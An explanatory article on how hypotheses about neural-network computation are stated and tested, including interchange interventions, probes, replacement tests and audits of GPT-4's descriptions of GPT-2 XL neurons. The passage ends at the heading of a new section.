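# Natural-language and formal-language statements of hypotheses about neural network computation

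## What a hypothesis about a network has to say, and how it can be tested

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network turns its inputs into outputs. Developers choose an architecture and a training process, and training then adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the outputs are good. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers don't need to understand the resulting mechanisms and almost never do. Anyone who has the weights can list every multiplication the network performs on a given input, but such a list explains very little. Researchers want a much shorter explanation, such as that one part of the network detects dates.

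Researchers state hypotheses about neural network computation in different languages. Some use free text, such as "this neuron responds to years". Others write a short program, or a causal model whose variables they match to parts of the network. The language affects what a researcher can state, how exactly they can state it, and which experiment could show it to be wrong.

### The parts of a network

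A neuron is the smallest unit of a network. It takes a weighted sum of numbers from the layer before it, applies a simple function (a common one turns negative numbers into zero) and outputs a single number. Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, also contain attention heads. A language model processes text as a sequence of words or pieces of words, and an attention head moves information between positions in that sequence. At each position, it computes a weight for every position it can draw on, then adds up information from those positions in proportion to the weights. A component is any part of a network that a hypothesis is about, such as a neuron, an attention head or a whole layer. A component's activation is the number or vector it produces on a given input.

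Components don't always make good units for explanation. Researchers have found many neurons that respond to several unrelated kinds of input, and Sharkey and colleagues describe the same problem in attention heads. One way around this is to look at combinations of neurons. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example in which two neurons hold two quantities, *a* and *b*, rotated by 20 degrees. When *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, the neurons hold about 0.94 and −0.34. When *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, they hold about 0.34 and 0.94. Neither neuron holds *a* on its own, but 0.94 times the first neuron minus 0.34 times the second equals *a*. A weighted combination like this is a direction in the space of activations, and a feature is a direction that researchers treat as standing for one concept or pattern.

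A claim about what a component computes is a scientific hypothesis because it goes beyond the observations behind it. Suppose someone looks at fifty inputs on which a neuron is active, finds a year in each of them, and concludes that the neuron responds to years. The conclusion also covers millions of inputs that nobody has looked at, so it may be false. Networks are unusually well suited to testing such claims because researchers can measure and alter everything in them, but only a little of what happens in weather, brains or economies. For a long time, researchers didn't take full advantage of this. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, criticized the field for relying on appealing pictures and intuition, and called for hypotheses that an experiment could prove wrong.

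### One hypothesis in three languages

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, use an example small enough to work through completely. A network takes in three digits, *x*, *y* and *z*, and outputs their sum. It never makes a mistake. A person doing this task might add the first two digits and then add the third, and perhaps the network does the same. In English, the hypothesis could read:

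> One place inside the network holds the sum of the first two digits.

As a program, it takes two lines:

```
s = x + y
return s + z
```

Stated as a causal model, the hypothesis is a set of variables and rules for computing some of them from others. The inputs *x*, *y* and *z* range over the digits 0 to 9, and the rules for the other variables are S₁ = *x* + *y*, *w* = *z* and S₂ = S₁ + *w*. The model comes with an alignment that matches S₁ to a location L₁ in the network, *w* to L₂, and S₂ to the output.

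The English sentence doesn't specify a location in the network or a range of inputs, so a critic who finds ten exceptions among the thousand possible triples can't tell whether they refute it. The most serious problem is the word "holds", which could mean either that an observer could work out the sum from the activation or that the rest of the network relies on the sum to produce its answer.

The program specifies the arithmetic exactly, but its two lines don't refer to a network. As a claim only about outputs, it is equivalent to a program that adds *y* and *z* first. It becomes a claim about mechanism only if someone stipulates that `s` corresponds to something inside the network, and even that doesn't specify where. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) holds that anyone who explains something in terms of computation is always committed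 to some causal reading of this kind, if only implicitly. Programmers rely on such a reading whenever they debug, because they ask what would have happened if a variable had held a different value.

The causal model and its alignment specify where the value is located and which inputs the hypothesis covers. They also specify that the network uses the value, because S₁ appears in the rule for S₂. If a researcher sets S₁ to 9, S₂ must become 9 + *w*, whatever *x* and *y* are. But the rule S₁ = *x* + *y* treats the addition as a single step, so it doesn't specify how the weights carry it out. A researcher who expects a good but imperfect match must also state separately how much failure to accept.

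The first of four criteria for comparing such statements is expressiveness, the range of computations that a language can describe. English is very expressive, since it has words for sarcasm and legal jargon as well as for addition. A formal language can describe only what its users can build from its primitives, or basic building blocks. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) audited neuron descriptions written by the language model GPT-4. They grant that English is intuitive and expressive, but add that its flexibility comes from vagueness, ambiguity and dependence on context.

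That flexibility makes statements less precise, meaning that their wording fixes their predictions less completely. Precision differs from falsifiability, which is how many possible results a hypothesis rules out in advance. Three digits can add up to any of 28 totals, from 0 to 27. For any given change at L₁, the causal model allows exactly one total and rules out the other 27. The statement "the activation at L₁ is not the same on every input" is perfectly precise but rules out almost nothing. Leavitt and Morcos find a similar weakness in claims that something exists. "There are neurons selective for curves" is falsifiable, but finding such neurons reveals little about how the network works. Leavitt and Morcos prefer a prediction that removing curve-selective neurons will lower accuracy on images of round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are.

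That prediction also meets the last criterion, testability by intervention, because it implies a definite result when someone changes an activation during a run.

### Swapping activations between two runs

Interventions matter because different hypotheses about a network can predict the same outputs. Under a rival hypothesis about the adder, L₁ holds only *x*, while *y* and *z* reach the output by other routes. A network built that way also computes *x* + *y* + *z*, so the two hypotheses predict the same output on all thousand triples, and neither ordinary inputs nor a benchmark score can distinguish them. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason to look inside models, because two models can behave identically while one relies on sound computation and the other on brittle shortcuts.

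An interchange intervention does separate them. The experimenter picks two inputs, a base and a source, say (1,2,3) and (4,5,6). The network first runs on the source, and the experimenter records the activation at L₁. Then the network runs on the base, except that the experimenter overwrites L₁ with the recorded activation and lets the later layers finish the computation from there. (Many researchers call the same operation activation patching.)

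Without a swap, the network outputs 6. If L₁ holds *x* + *y*, the swap carries over 4 + 5 = 9. The *z* still comes from the base input, so the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. If L₁ holds only *x*, the swap carries over only the 4, and the output should be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9.

One pair of inputs is rarely enough. If L₁ held only *y*, the output would be 1 + 5 + 3, which is also 9, because *x* and *y* happen to rise by the same amount between this base and this source. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* works through the adder with a different base, (1,3,5), and there every candidate predicts a different number:

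| What L₁ holds | Base (1,2,3), source (4,5,6) | Base (1,3,5), source (4,5,6) |
|---|---|---|
| *x* + *y* | 12 | 14 |
| only *x* | 9 | 12 |
| only *y* | 9 | 11 |
| *x* + *y* + *z*, which the output copies | 15 | 15 |
| nothing that the output depends on | 6 | 9 |

For any base (*x*, *y*, *z*) and source (*x*′, *y*′, *z*′), the original hypothesis predicts *x*′ + *y*′ + *z*, and the rival with only *x* at L₁ predicts *x*′ + *y* + *z*. These predictions differ by *y*′ − *y*, so they agree only when the two *y* digits are equal, which happens in a tenth of cases. A thousand triples allow a million ordered pairs, and the predictions differ on 900,000 of them, whereas they never differed on ordinary inputs.

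Researchers summarize many such trials with interchange intervention accuracy, which *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) defines as the proportion of matched interventions, on the hypothesized algorithm and on the network, that give the same output. Over the million pairs, the accuracy of the hypothesis about the adder is 100 percent if the hypothesis is true and 10 percent if L₁ holds only *x*.

Even if L₁ does nothing, the score is 6.7 percent. In 670 of the 10,000 ways of choosing *x*, *y*, *x*′ and *y*′, the two sums are equal, as with 1 + 2 and 3 + 0. The hypothesis correctly predicts no change in those cases, even though the component is idle. A low score therefore needs to be compared with a baseline before anyone reads it as partial success. In their 2021 experiments, Geiger and colleagues addressed this by concentrating on pairs where the swap changes the causal model's output, because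 an idle component scores zero on those pairs.

A perfect score on every pair would be strong evidence for the hypothesis, because it would show that each change to S₁ has an equivalent change at L₁. The formal theory of causal abstraction describes what this implies about the whole network. Real networks seldom come close to a perfect score. Stanford AI Lab notes that a network can have perfect accuracy on its task but imperfect interchange intervention accuracy, because its solution is good but doesn't follow the proposed algorithm.

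The result also depends on which inputs the experimenter uses. If *y* were 0 in every triple, *x* and *x* + *y* would be the same number, and the experimenter could not tell them apart by swapping. Lee and colleagues describe a more troubling case, in which a translation model is tested on toy data where all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A neuron that makes the model choose the masculine Spanish article could be responding to doctors, which would be a bias, or to men, which would be correct grammar. Distinguishing the two requires inputs with female doctors or men who aren't doctors. They also list problems with interventions on real models. Changing one feature often alters several behaviours at once, the same change works on one sentence and fails on a similar one, and quite different features can seem to control the same behaviour. The adder has none of these problems,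 so it is a good illustration but makes the work look easier than it is.

### Encoded information and used information

The two meanings of "holds" match a distinction made throughout the field between encoding information and using it. A component encodes information if an observer could work it out from the component's activation. The network uses that information if later steps depend on it to produce the output. Geiger and colleagues built an adder that encodes information it doesn't use. One of its three inner cells computes *x* + *y*, another computes *x* + *y* + *z*, and the third repeats *z*. The output copies the *x* + *y* + *z* cell and gives the other two a weight of zero.

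On the input (1,2,3), the cells contain 3, 6 and 3. The cell that computes *x* + *y* contains the sum of the first two digits on every one of the thousand triples. But replacing its value with the 9 from (4,5,6) leaves the output at 6. The English hypothesis is therefore true of this cell if it means that the cell contains the sum, but false if it means that the network uses the cell's value to produce the output. The causal model aligned to the same cell is false, since it predicted an output of 12.

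The standard tool for finding encoded information is a probe, a small model trained to predict a property from a component's activations. A linear probe does this with a weighted sum. High accuracy shows that the information is there, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation accesses. In the adder, a linear probe can succeed before the network computes anything, because applying the weights 1, 1 and 0 to the three raw digits gives exactly *x* + *y*. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) gives information already present in the input as one reason a probe's accuracy can mislead.

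The gap also appears in real networks. Geiger and colleagues trained a version of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then looked for where the model held the relation between the objects of the two sentences. Using probes, they found it at nearly every location they tried, but interchange interventions identified only a few where it affected the answer in the predicted way. Leavitt and Morcos describe a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. When a later team removed it, the network detected sentiment almost as well as before. The same problem arises in neuroscience. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026), neuroscientists can decode the category of an object a person sees from much of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how the person will categorise it.

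Amnesic probing tests whether a network uses the information a probe has found, by removing that information and measuring the change in behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) summarises the result that a probe's performance need not correlate with how much the task depends on the information. Removal can also disrupt the network in ways unrelated to that information, so the experimenters separately remove the same number of randomly chosen directions as a control, which *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes.

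Another remedy is to shift the information by a known amount. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) gives a formula for scoring this test. Let *f* be the value that a probe reads, δ*f* the shift, and *g* the function that gives the correct output for each value of *f*. The intervention loss is the average of (*ỹ* − *g*(*f* + δ*f*))², where *ỹ* is the network's output after the shift. For the adder on (1,2,3), *f* is 3 and *g*(*f*) is *f* + 3, so a shift of 6 should bring the output to 12. The adder with the idle cell still outputs 6, so its squared error is 36, even though the probe reads that cell perfectly.

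Showing that a network uses a component may not be enough to show that the component represents something. In their 2025 paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues also require that the component be able to represent it incorrectly. A working adder meets this condition during an interchange intervention, when L₁ holds a 9 although the input digits it should sum are 1 and 2. This incorrect intermediate sum explains the incorrect total of 12.

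### Predicting, intervening and replacing

The least demanding way to test a hypothesis is to predict the activation on new inputs and compare the predictions with the actual activations, without changing the network. This works for free text if a reader, either a person or a model, can turn the text into predictions. For L₁, the reader would predict 9 on (4,5,6) and 3 on (1,2,3). The comparison can expose a bad description, but a perfect result establishes only that the component encodes the information, so the idle cell also passes.

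Interchange interventions test whether the network uses the information a component is said to hold, and they require a hypothesis that implies the result of each swap. A replacement test goes further by running the hypothesis as code in place of the component. In the adder, the experimenter would disconnect L₁, compute *x* + *y* in ordinary code, and write the result where the activation used to be. If the network still adds correctly, the code has supplied what the later layers needed. If L₁ had held only *x*, with *y* arriving by another route, the network would now count *y* twice and output *x* + 2*y* + *z*, which is wrong for the 900 of the 1,000 triples where *y* isn't 0. The test therefore separates the two hypotheses without a source input.

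Before this test can be applied to the English sentence, somebody has to translate it into code and decide everything the sentence left open. Even the two-line program needs an added rule for turning the number 9 into the vector that stands for 9, because the later layers take in an activation, which is usually a long vector. The code must also reproduce everything that the later layers take from the component, whereas an interchange intervention can swap a single feature and leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

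A replacement test can also fail to expose a false hypothesis. In the adder with the idle cell, the experimenter could replace that cell with any code and the totals would still be correct. The test therefore needs a comparison with a deliberately wrong replacement, such as a constant zero. If the network does just as well with the zero, the code's success is no evidence for the hypothesis.

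## GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 neurons and the audit that tested them

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) used GPT-4 to write a short English description of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. Researchers had usually inspected neurons by hand, which isn't practical in a network with tens of billions of parameters. Each description is a free-text hypothesis about one neuron, and the team devised a way to score all of them automatically. Later that year, Huang and colleagues tested some of the best-scoring descriptions more strictly and found that they were often wrong.

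### How GPT-4 described and scored a neuron

*Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes the method. The team ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 text excerpts and, for each neuron, selected the 20 that activated it most. GPT-4 received these excerpts with the neuron's activation at each token (a word or piece of a word) and described the neuron in a short phrase, such as "days of the week". Then GPT-4, acting as the simulator, received the phrase and some test excerpts without activations, and predicted the activation at each token.

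The score is the correlation coefficient between the predicted and real activations. It equals 1 when the two rise and fall in exact proportion and is close to 0 when they are unrelated. If a neuron's activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 4, 0 and 2, a simulator that predicts 0, 0, 10, 0 and 5 scores 1, because only the proportions count. A simulator that predicts 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0 misses one of the two tokens on which the neuron is active but still scores 0.875.

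Most neurons are inactive on most text, so a random sample often contains almost no activity to predict. The scores that Huang and colleagues later examined therefore came from ten excerpts per neuron, five with very strong activations and five drawn at random.

Bills and colleagues also had a more demanding test. During a run of GPT-2 XL, they overwrote the neuron's activations with the simulator's predictions and measured how far the model's probabilities for the next token moved from their normal values. If *D* stands for the size of that movement, the score is

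1 − *D*(simulated activations) / *D*(average activation)

where the denominator comes from a run in which the neuron is stuck at its average. A perfect description scores 1, and one that does no better than the average scores 0. This is a replacement test in which the description and its reader together take the place of the neuron, and it has the comparison with an uninformative replacement built in. It was also expensive, so the team mostly relied on the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy.

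Most descriptions scored poorly. OpenAI's summary of the project, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports more than 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, which means that, according to GPT-4, the description accounts for most of the neuron's strongest activity. Huang and colleagues count about 1,700 such neurons, or 0.6 percent of the total. Scores were lower in later layers and much lower in larger models. They improved when a more capable model wrote the descriptions, or when GPT-4 thought up counterexamples and revised its description after seeing the neuron's activations on them. People still wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did.

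Each of these scores depends on both the description and the simulator that reads it. An accurate description scores low if the simulator misunderstands it, and a vague one scores high if the simulator guesses correctly what it was supposed to mean. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) call this a key limitation in their survey, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, because a high score may reflect the simulator's skill at matching patterns. In the worst case, the descriptions could work as a private code that GPT-4 writes and deciphers but that tells people nothing. Bills and colleagues checked for this by asking people to compare descriptions, and people preferred the ones with higher scores. But larger simulators were more accurate than smaller ones, and none matched a human, so the same description can get quite different scores from different readers. The two-line program for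 the adder doesn't have this problem, since every computer that runs it gets the same sum.

### Descriptions as sets of strings

Huang and colleagues gave the reader a much narrower task, which is to decide which strings a description covers. They treat the description as the claim that the neuron's activation is above zero on those strings and no others. "Years between 2000 and 2003" covers "2000", "2001", "2002" and "2003", but also "the year before 2002" and endless other phrases, so any experiment can test only a finite sample. Huang and colleagues also had to decide whether "between" includes 2000 and 2003 themselves. They decided that it does, and remark that explanations in English often need further explanation.

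Such a claim fails if the neuron is inactive on "2001", which the description covers, or active on "pizza", which it doesn't. Precision is the share of covered strings that activate the neuron, so it is low when a description is too broad. Recall is the share of activating strings that the description covers, so it is low when a description is too narrow. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only if both are high.

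The audit covered 300 neurons, drawn at random from the 1,700 with a score of at least 0.8. To test whether a description was too broad, the researchers had GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, list 20 words or phrases that fitted it and write a sentence around each. To test whether it was too narrow, they searched a large body of text for tokens that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether each one fitted. They checked the sentences by hand and found over 95 percent valid. Most of the mistakes concerned spelling, because GPT-3.5 doesn't see the individual letters in a token. For descriptions that involved spelling, the researchers used a small program instead. They also threw out sentences where the description was too ambiguous to tell whether a word fitted.

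The average precision was 0.64 and the average recall was 0.50, for an F1 of 0.56. So even for the best descriptions in the collection, the neuron was inactive on about a third of the strings its description covered, and the description missed half of the strings on which the neuron was active. Descriptions paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero, so GPT-4's descriptions did much better than chance.

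Perhaps several neurons with similar descriptions share the work of representing a concept. To test this, Huang and colleagues trained a linear probe on groups of such neurons, and another on random groups from the same layer:

| F1 | One neuron | Two | Four | Sixteen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons with matching descriptions | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Random neurons | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.69 |

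The scores rise, but the advantage over random neurons shrinks from 0.31 to 0.04. Huang and colleagues suspect that the first few neurons already include most of the relevant ones. With sixteen neurons, the probe can extract the concept from almost any group, and the descriptions hardly help in choosing the group.

Some of the mistakes suggest better descriptions. The neuron described as responding to "days of the week" was also active on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and the days it didn't respond to were ones that didn't follow "on". GPT-4 described another neuron as responding to "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". When the researchers replaced each adjective with its opposite, so that "a minor turning point" became "a major turning point", the neuron was about as active as before. They inspected 100 descriptions that were too narrow and found at least six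 where the neuron also responded to opposites. More often, the other text that activated the neuron shared a coherent concept unrelated to the description.

GPT-4's scores did not predict these failures. Across the 300 neurons, the correlation between score and F1 was −0.1. All 300 had scored at least 0.8, so this weak correlation doesn't show that low-scoring descriptions are just as good.

Huang and colleagues explain how a bad description can get a high score. Suppose the description is "the years 2000 and 2001", but the neuron is active only on "2000". The simulator wrongly predicts activity on "2001", but this lowers the score only if "2001" appears in one of the five random excerpts. The other five are chosen for their strong activations, which come from "2000". If a fraction *p* of all excerpts contain "2001", the chance of catching the mistake is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵, or roughly 5*p*. For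 *p* = 0.1 percent, that is about 0.5 percent, so the description would get a perfect score about 199 times out of 200. Raising the chance to 50 percent would take 693 random excerpts. The audit detects the mistake immediately because half of the strings drawn from the description are "2001", which gives a precision score of 0.50.

That argument covers descriptions that are too broad. Descriptions that are too narrow can score well because the strongest activations dominate the correlation. In the five-token example above, the simulator lost only 0.125 by missing the weaker activation, although its recall was one half. The audit treats every activation above zero alike. That is fair if the description is meant as a definition, but OpenAI claimed only that the best descriptions account for most of a neuron's strongest activity, and the audit doesn't refute that weaker claim.

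### Newer scores, and random networks

Members of the OpenAI team had already noticed that the descriptions were too broad. The team's credits list Leo Gao as the first to notice this and as the discoverer of a "don't stop" neuron. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the similar example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" has high recall because it covers every activation, but low precision because the feature is inactive on most occurrences of "stop". EleutherAI concludes that simulation scoring favours recall.

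According to *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), most evaluations have the same bias because they compare a description only with the inputs that activate a neuron most. The description "any text at all" would pass such a test. To avoid this bias, the paper uses the correlation coefficient. OpenAI's scores were also correlations, so the weakness that Huang and colleagues found came more from the ten excerpts used to compute the scores than from the statistic.

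Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, devised two sanity checks for the scores used to evaluate explanations. Evaluators often use labels that record where a concept occurs, and a useful score should change when those labels are altered. Many common scores didn't, even after massive changes to the labels. For example, if someone doubles the number of words labelled "colour words" and keeps all the old ones, a score based only on recall can't fall, even if the added words have nothing to do with colour.

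Simulating every token takes a lot of computation, so many researchers now use simpler tests. In a detection test, a language model uses the description to pick out excerpts that activate the component. In a fuzzing test, some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the language model judges whether they are the ones that activate the component. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used fuzzing to compare trained Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with versions whose weights had been replaced with random numbers. They trained sparse autoencoders on both versions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list, and researchers often describe these features instead of neurons. A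 Llama model with 70 billion parameters wrote and tested descriptions of 100 features from each autoencoder.

In the larger models, features of the random networks scored about as well as features of the trained ones. But scores fell almost to chance when Heap and colleagues gave the trained model fresh noise in place of each word's usual vector, so the test did reject some features.

The descriptions of the random networks may well have been true. A network with random weights still produces similar activations each time the same word appears, so a feature can track one word, and a description such as "the word 'Tuesday'" can be accurate. Heap and colleagues found that features of random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens, even in late layers, whereas features of trained networks depended less on particular tokens in deeper layers. An accurate description can therefore cover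 only the input and miss whatever training added, and it would still pass the audit's string test.

Random networks don't always score this well. A random version of the smallest Pythia model scored noticeably lower than the trained one, and earlier researchers found clear differences between random and trained networks in one-layer transformers and in models of chess games. The problem also isn't limited to explanations written in English. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that probes and even causal analyses can yield plausible explanations of random networks. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a dead salmon seemed to respond to photographs of people. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each finding against an explicit alternative, as the swaps in the adder tested *x* + *y* against *x* alone.

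### Swapping the neurons that GPT-4 described

Huang and colleagues ran interchange interventions to test whether GPT-2 XL uses what its neurons encode. They illustrate the method with the prompt "The year after 2023 is", which a model should complete with "2024". If a neuron represents the year, giving it the activation it had on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to "2001".

For the experiments, they chose six concepts that appear in about 27 percent of GPT-4's descriptions, with two tasks for each:

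| Concept | Share of descriptions | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 13% | converting units, comparing numbers |
| Verbs | 9% | tense, transitive and intransitive verbs |
| Locations | 4% | naming a capital, naming a landmark's city |
| Names of people | 1% | choosing "he" or "she", naming someone's office |
| Time expressions | 0.3% | tense, naming the next day |
| Plurals | 0.1% | matching a verb, matching a pronoun |

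The audit used only prompts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, with 256 pairs of prompts for each task. Since one neuron might have little effect alone, the audit swapped neurons in groups, ranging from the top 1 percent of a ranking to all the neurons in the layers under study. It compared a random ranking, a ranking by GPT-4's confidence that the concept explained the neuron, and a ranking by token-activation correlation, which is high for neurons that are active on tokens expressing the concept and inactive on the other tokens in the test prompts.

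Swapping all the neurons had an effect on every task, so the relevant information does pass through them. The token-activation correlation was by far the best guide to which neurons mattered. In the first layer, the top 20 percent of neurons by this measure accounted for 80 percent of the effect. GPT-4's descriptions were about as useful as picking neurons at random, so they would have been almost no help to someone who wanted to edit the model's behaviour. For numbers, the descriptions beat random choice but still did much worse than the correlation.

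The correlation had an advantage because it used the test prompts, while GPT-4 worked from unrelated excerpts. This may explain some of the gap between their results, but not why the descriptions did no better than chance. Huang and colleagues also found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer as predicted, and even the best rankings required swapping hundreds.

### What activates a neuron and what it does

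GPT-4 had described only the inputs that activate each neuron, and these don't always show what effect the neuron has. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on periods. It might make the model start the next word with a capital letter or help it count sentences, and the description "periods" would be true in either case. Huang and colleagues make a similar point about "numerical values", which could describe both an early neuron that detects a number and a later one that compares two numbers.

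Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that pushes the model towards the word "John". It does this both for a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for a prompt about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John. The neuron's effect can be described in a few words, even though its inputs mix two unrelated subjects.

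Some researchers now test descriptions against effects like these. Feldhus and Kopf's survey lists Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) among those who use output-based evaluation, which tests a description by intervening on the component. Gur-Arieh and colleagues combine this with an input-based measure, the difference in average activation between text that fits the description and text that doesn't. Intervention is still rare, used by only three studies in the survey's overview, while eleven use simulation.

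A description of effects is easier to refute by intervention. If the Llama neuron promotes "John", then increasing its effect should make "John" more likely, and switching it off should make "John" less likely. The English sentence still doesn't specify how much the likelihood should change, or in which contexts.

### The argument from vagueness

Huang and colleagues doubt that English is a good medium for these hypotheses. One of GPT-4's descriptions, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", could mean that the neuron responds to every mark that ends a sentence, and most of all to periods, or that it responds only to periods. The description is therefore right on one of these readings whether or not the neuron is active on question marks. "Years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s" has the same flaw, as do the more than 30 percent of descriptions that contain the phrase "related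 to". For example, "mentions of pizza and related food items" could include all Italian food, or only pizza toppings.

Vagueness does little harm in conversation, because people can ask each other what they meant. Huang and colleagues note that people can't do this with automatically generated descriptions, and that it would be cumbersome anyway with thousands of them. Someone could define a stricter fragment of English for the explainer model to use, but people would need training to read it. In that case, the researchers would rather use an existing formalism with exact rules, such as a programming language. Others later built a restricted language of this kind, called semantic regexes, for describing features.

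The argument shows that many of GPT-4's descriptions rule out too little. It doesn't explain the low scores in the audit, because Huang and colleagues removed the ambiguous sentences before scoring the descriptions. The description of the days-of-the-week neuron failed on clear cases, and a program with a list of the seven days would have failed on the same sentences. English can express a better hypothesis, such as "names of days and websites after the word 'on'", but GPT-4 didn't propose it.

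Descriptions of spelling and other visible forms did have a higher precision score than the rest, 0.78 compared with 0.62. This may mean that exact wording helps, or only that such patterns are easier to identify. Patterns like these are the easiest to express in a programming language. "Technology-related words", another of GPT-4's descriptions, is harder to express because no short rule decides whether "Ubuntu" belongs. A programmer could write a long list or have the program call a language model, but the model would then have to interpret the description, which the formal language was supposed to make unnecessary.

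### Was the explainer or the neuron at fault?

Even in a suitable language, GPT-4 may have been a poor explainer, or single neurons may have no short description. Chandan Singh, Aliyah Hsu and others tested an automatic explainer under easier conditions, in an experiment that Atkinson and Feucht summarize. They built artificial components that each responded to one known theme, such as mathematics or sarcasm. A language model recovered the right theme for 88 percent of them, and for about 67 percent when the researchers added a lot of noise or limited the available text. These results suggest that English and an automatic explainer are adequate when a component responds to a single theme, though the results may be inflated because the text came from the same dataset as the themes.

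Bills and colleagues also used GPT-4's English descriptions and the same score to study directions in activation space instead of single neurons. They started from random directions in layer 10 of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 described each direction, the researchers adjusted the direction so that its activations came closer to the simulator's predictions, and then they repeated both steps. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for single neurons in the same layer. This shows that English sentences can fit some directions in the layer much better than they fit its neurons, but not that GPT-2 XL uses those directions, because the search optimized the score itself.

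Results like these helped persuade much of the field to give up on single neurons. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was a mistake. Cammarata had started the OpenAI project, which found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. From preliminary audits of a modern model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of neurons have one main job and about 7 percent have two related jobs, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately.

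On this view, many neurons that look like random mixtures grew from one pattern. One neuron began by detecting "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then became active on "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A short description of this neuron could easily fail a string test even though its activity makes sense. Tools can also make a neuron look like a mixture. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to have unrelated functions, but it was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it used only the preceding words.

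Cammarata acknowledges that the 90 percent figure depends on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one job. Since the 2023 audit included every activation above zero, its results and Cammarata's can both be right. The two studies also concern different models, and better descriptions of Qwen's neurons don't prove that GPT-2's were describable.

Shone and Dunlap reached a similar conclusion by looking at what neurons add to a model's output. In about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. The single-neuron swaps in GPT-2 XL may therefore have failed even where the descriptions were correct, because swapping one neuron will rarely change an answer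 that many neurons contribute to.

Groups of well-chosen neurons do affect a model's behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that about a hundred neurons are enough to control a model's behaviour on one task. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by what activates them and by what they contribute to the output, and could steer behaviour about as well as with methods that need training. They used automated descriptions to help select the neurons, but also the activating passages and a direct reading of each neuron's output, so the descriptions alone don't explain the result.

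The best evidence that GPT-4 was a weak explainer comes from *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, who work with Cammarata at the interpretability company Goodfire. They had AI agents run experiments on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and then describe the neurons in English. Using only the description, another model could tell with 95 percent accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron or was random text. It could also write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. The researchers also switched a neuron off and put simulated activations in its place, which repaired 73 percent of the damage they considered repairable.

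English was good enough for all three tests. But random text makes an easy comparison, just as five random excerpts seldom expose a wrong prediction about "2001". A description that is much too broad would still separate most activating passages from random ones. The replacement test is harder to pass because the simulated activations have to serve the same function in the network as the real ones, but it covers only the range where the neuron is strongly active. Tigges and colleagues say that neurons have most of their influence in this range. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in the parts of the network they studied, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent.

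inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9 percent limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the number that the model had to keep for each token rose from about 14,000 in the smallest version to about 286,000 in the largest. The author hasn't yet tested the claim that 90 percent of neurons have one main job, and these counts are compatible with it. But if it takes hundreds of thousands of neurons to predict one token, then even a correct sentence about each of them would leave out how they work together. OpenAI had listed this among the limits of its method in 2023, along with the hope of one day describing whole circuits of neurons and attention heads.

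## Natural language autoencoders and texts that must rebuild an activation

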